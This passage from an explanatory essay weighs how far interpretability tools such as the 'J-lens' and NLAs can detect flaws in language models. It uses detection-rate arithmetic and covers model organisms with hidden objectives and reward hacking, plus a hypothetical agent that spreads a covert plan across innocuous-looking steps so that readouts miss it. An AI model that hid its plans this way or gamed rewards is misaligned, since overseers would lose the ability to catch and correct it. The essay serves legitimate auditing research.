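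In general, if p is the share of models with a flaw, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The table keeps p at 10% and f at 5% and changes only the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |
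| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

A clean result provides no information in the top row, where the tool flags flawed and sound models equally often, but is quite reassuring in the bottom row. An auditor needs to know the detection rate to tell which row applies. The false-alarm rate matters much less for clean results. If the tool with 60% detection flagged 30% of sound models, a clean result would still lower the chance of a flaw to 6%, but a flag would raise it only to 18%. The starting chance of a flaw also matters, and nobody knows it for real models. If half of all models had a flaw, a clean result from the original tool would leave a 30% chance.

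Auditors who used an NLA on the flawed Haiku 3.5 model without access to its training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. This is the closest thing to a measured detection rate, but it is a strict measure because the auditors had to explain the flaw, not just notice that something was wrong. It also comes from repeated audits of a single model, so it gives little indication of how many different flaws the same method would find.

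Researchers need to test a tool on many flawed models to show that it has a high detection rate. A tool that catches the flaws in two out of two models could still have a detection rate of only 50%, since a tool with that rate would catch both a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, researchers would need to test 59 flawed models without a miss. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on two model organisms, and they already knew the flaws when they chose which words to count.

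### Causes that a readout could miss

A model may carry out a heavily practised behaviour without using any readable concept. This is well established for at least one harmless skill, as Sonnet 4.5 wraps lines correctly without a readable character count. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that enough reinforcement could likewise turn a misaligned behaviour into a fixed circuit that bypasses the J-space. This is conjecture, and the most relevant result points the other way, since deception words became more frequent in the reward-hacking model after it had practised cheating on coding tasks. Much longer practice might have made them less frequent, but the experiment doesn't test this.

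An auditor might try to guard against such misses by first checking that the lens can read the concept when the model clearly needs it. This would catch some problems, such as a word missing from the vocabulary. But the line-wrapping case would have passed the check, because numbers appeared in the readout when someone asked how long the line was. Since Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks use the J-space, they can't say in advance when a clean readout is informative.

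Many ideas have no one-word name, and the J-lens can show only fragments of longer names. This weakness has been demonstrated, but it is less clear whether it has hidden a harmful plan from an auditor. In his commentary on the J-lens paper, Neel Nanda suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in single tokens, because a word like "reward" is fairly ambiguous. This might explain why the automated investigator did much worse with the J-lens than with an NLA on the transcript about even numbers. Nanda also considers it possible that the investigator's set-up or the answer key was at fault.

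A tool's coverage can also vary between models simply because their vocabularies differ. Nanda's group was able to find signs that Qwen was interpreting an ambiguous sentence because Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases like "what does it mean". Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent the same thing, but that the lens can't show it because they lack such tokens. If so, finding nothing in one of these models would be weaker evidence of absence than finding nothing in Qwen, even with the same tool and prompt.

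Early layers are a known blind spot, but it is uncertain whether they contain anything an auditor would want to see. Some of the word lists from later layers make no sense to a human reader. Auditors will tend to treat such a list as a clean result, although it could contain something relevant that they failed to recognise.

A plan spread over many steps might look harmless at each step. For instance, an agent could copy a file, change a permission an hour later and send a message the next day, with nothing suspicious in the readout for any single action. The model wouldn't have to keep the whole plan in the J-space, because its attention heads can retrieve earlier information when it becomes useful. This is also conjecture, since the J-lens case studies concentrate on moments when a model reads something important or makes a decision, and don't test whether the lens would reveal a plan of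 this kind.

A chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers has to pass through written tokens. This limits how much of a long plan the model can keep out of its text, and gives a monitor that reads the text a chance to catch the plan. Nanda expects this protection to weaken as models learn to do more between one token and the next, and therefore wants internal tools as a backup for monitoring the chain of thought.

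Signs of a flaw are stronger at some tokens than at others, so an auditor could miss the flaw by reading the wrong ones. In the reward-hacking model, deception words were strongest at a forced "I" and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply, perhaps because the flaw had become tied to the model's representation of itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that signs of a hidden motive appear at 1% of the tokens in a long response. An auditor who reads 50 random tokens has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance of missing them all. The detection rate for that response would be only about 39%, even with a tool that never misread an activation.

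The choice of prompt matters at least as much. The reward-hacking model showed no deception words on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested it only on recipes and history questions would have found no sign of a problem in a badly flawed model. In the model with the hidden objective, however, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when it multiplied 17 by 23. Some flaws are therefore visible well outside the situations in which they affect behaviour and others aren't, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw can't tell in advance which kind it is.

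Searching for particular words can also fail. An auditor who searched the model with the hidden objective for "secretly" and "trick" might have missed the words that pointed to its flaw. Reading the whole list avoids this, but someone has to notice that "reward" is odd among words like "assistant" and "chat". The logit lens missed both telltale words in this model, so a clean result from that tool would have been wrong.

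### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers can calculate a detection rate for model organisms because they know which models are flawed. Developers worry mainly about flaws that nobody planted, and there are reasons to think these are harder to find.

Nanda was very impressed that the J-lens revealed the hidden objective, but is unsure how far the result would carry over to real models. Training a model organism tends to disturb its internals, for example by making it represent the narrow subject of its training all the time. This could be why "reward" and "bias" appeared during a multiplication. A flaw that arose gradually, as a small part of a much larger training run, might leave no such trace. Nanda is less impressed by the reward-hacking result, because broad misalignment of that kind probably has a strong direction that many methods could detect. If he is right, detection rates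 from model organisms overstate how often the tool would find flaws in real models.

A commenter on Nanda's 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* thinks that the internals of a real product may be a much better guide than its words, more so than academic studies would suggest. In studies of model organisms, simply questioning the model often works well, but researchers have put little effort into making those models sound trustworthy. Companies put far more effort into how their products come across. Even if internal tools do better than questioning, both could still have lower detection rates for natural flaws.

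The tools have found some natural faults, including the mistranslated training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Such cases show that detection is possible, but not how often it succeeds. In most of them the model's behaviour had already attracted attention, and there is no list of the natural faults that the tools missed. Developers could start one by saving readouts from before a release and checking them whenever a new fault is found. Over several releases, they would learn how often the readouts had shown signs of a fault, at least for faults that eventually affected behaviour.

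Training can also make internal readouts less reliable, so a rate that researchers measure on one model may not hold for its successor.

### Relying on interpretability for assurance

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-lens "a useful addition to the auditing toolkit", but they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. They hope auditors will be able to rely on the lens more after further work on its limitations and on how much of a model's reasoning it covers. Anthropic has since revised the lens, and Lindsey has written that the company needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour in training and deployment, but that statement doesn't withdraw the paper's caution.

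Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a more ambitious goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. His argument starts from the weakness of behavioural tests. A model's own statements are poor evidence of whether it is deceitful, and he compares relying on them to asking people whether they are terrorists.

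Amodei based this optimism on recent progress in tracing circuits and on an exercise in which teams had to find a deliberately planted flaw. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That date is only weeks away, and the published evidence falls well short of the goal. The NLA auditors usually failed to explain a planted flaw, and Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5's suspicion that it was being tested contributed to its refusal of a harmful request. The longer forecast could still be right.

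Nanda used to think interpretability was the most promising route to reliable safeguards, but argues against that view in the 2025 post. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can easily fake its words, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. Nanda thinks this holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, which has equally deep problems. Its tools make errors and miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to measure progress against, and a model may contain many rare, messy special cases that no simple explanation covers. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, and Nanda asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" For superintelligent systems, Nanda concludes that "we will likely not reach high reliability" with interpretability or any other current approach, though large numbers of AI researchers might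 change this.

One reply to the post proposes a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another commenter answers that explanations so far account for at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers have tried to explain. A second objection is that an explanation can include things nobody has understood, for example through the exact strengths of SAE features whose labels are slightly wrong. NLAs, a newer tool, also leave much of each activation unexplained. The proposal is sound in principle, but current tools are far from making it work.

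Nanda's position has changed little since then. In a September 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda reported no longer believing that interpretability could guarantee a model's honesty. Nanda didn't expect anything else to provide such a guarantee either, but warned against giving up on the field. Nanda also praised linear probes as a simple, boring technique that works. In December, Nanda argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks, and pointed out that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness.

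The J-lens made Nanda more enthusiastic about using interpretability to suggest explanations for strange behaviour that an auditor might not have thought of. But Nanda also writes, "I do not expect it to reliably flag everything important going on", and predicts many false positives. Nanda adds that basically no existing interpretability technique meets that standard. If the lens suggested that a model had silently recognised a test, Nanda would be moderately more confident that it had.

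Nanda and Amodei disagree partly about what counts as reliable. Nanda loosely suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2027 goal was to detect "most" problems, which the invented tool would meet with its 60% detection rate, even though a model that passed would still have a 4.5% chance of being flawed. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the tool would need a detection rate of about 99.1%, and researchers would have to test it on around 350 flawed models without a miss to establish that rate. A tool could therefore meet Anthropic's goal and be very useful for finding faults without justifying much confidence in a model that passed. Amodei also expects a dependable diagnostic tool within a decade, while Nanda doubts that human researchers will ever produce one.

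Another approach is to depend less on detection. AI control research aims to keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to. It usually assumes that the model's statements can't be trusted and limits what the model can do. A missed flaw is then less dangerous, although the limits may also make the model less useful.

Nanda favours a portfolio of imperfect methods, in which a tool can help without being more accurate than the others if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an auditor uses two tools, each with the 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the invented example. If their errors are independent, two clean results lower the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.9%. If they always flag the same models, the chance stays at 4.5% after the second result. The J-lens and NLAs read the same activations, so each probably shares more misses with the other than with a behavioural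 test. An auditor who already has a clean J-lens readout may therefore learn more from a good behavioural test than from an NLA, even if the NLA is better on its own.
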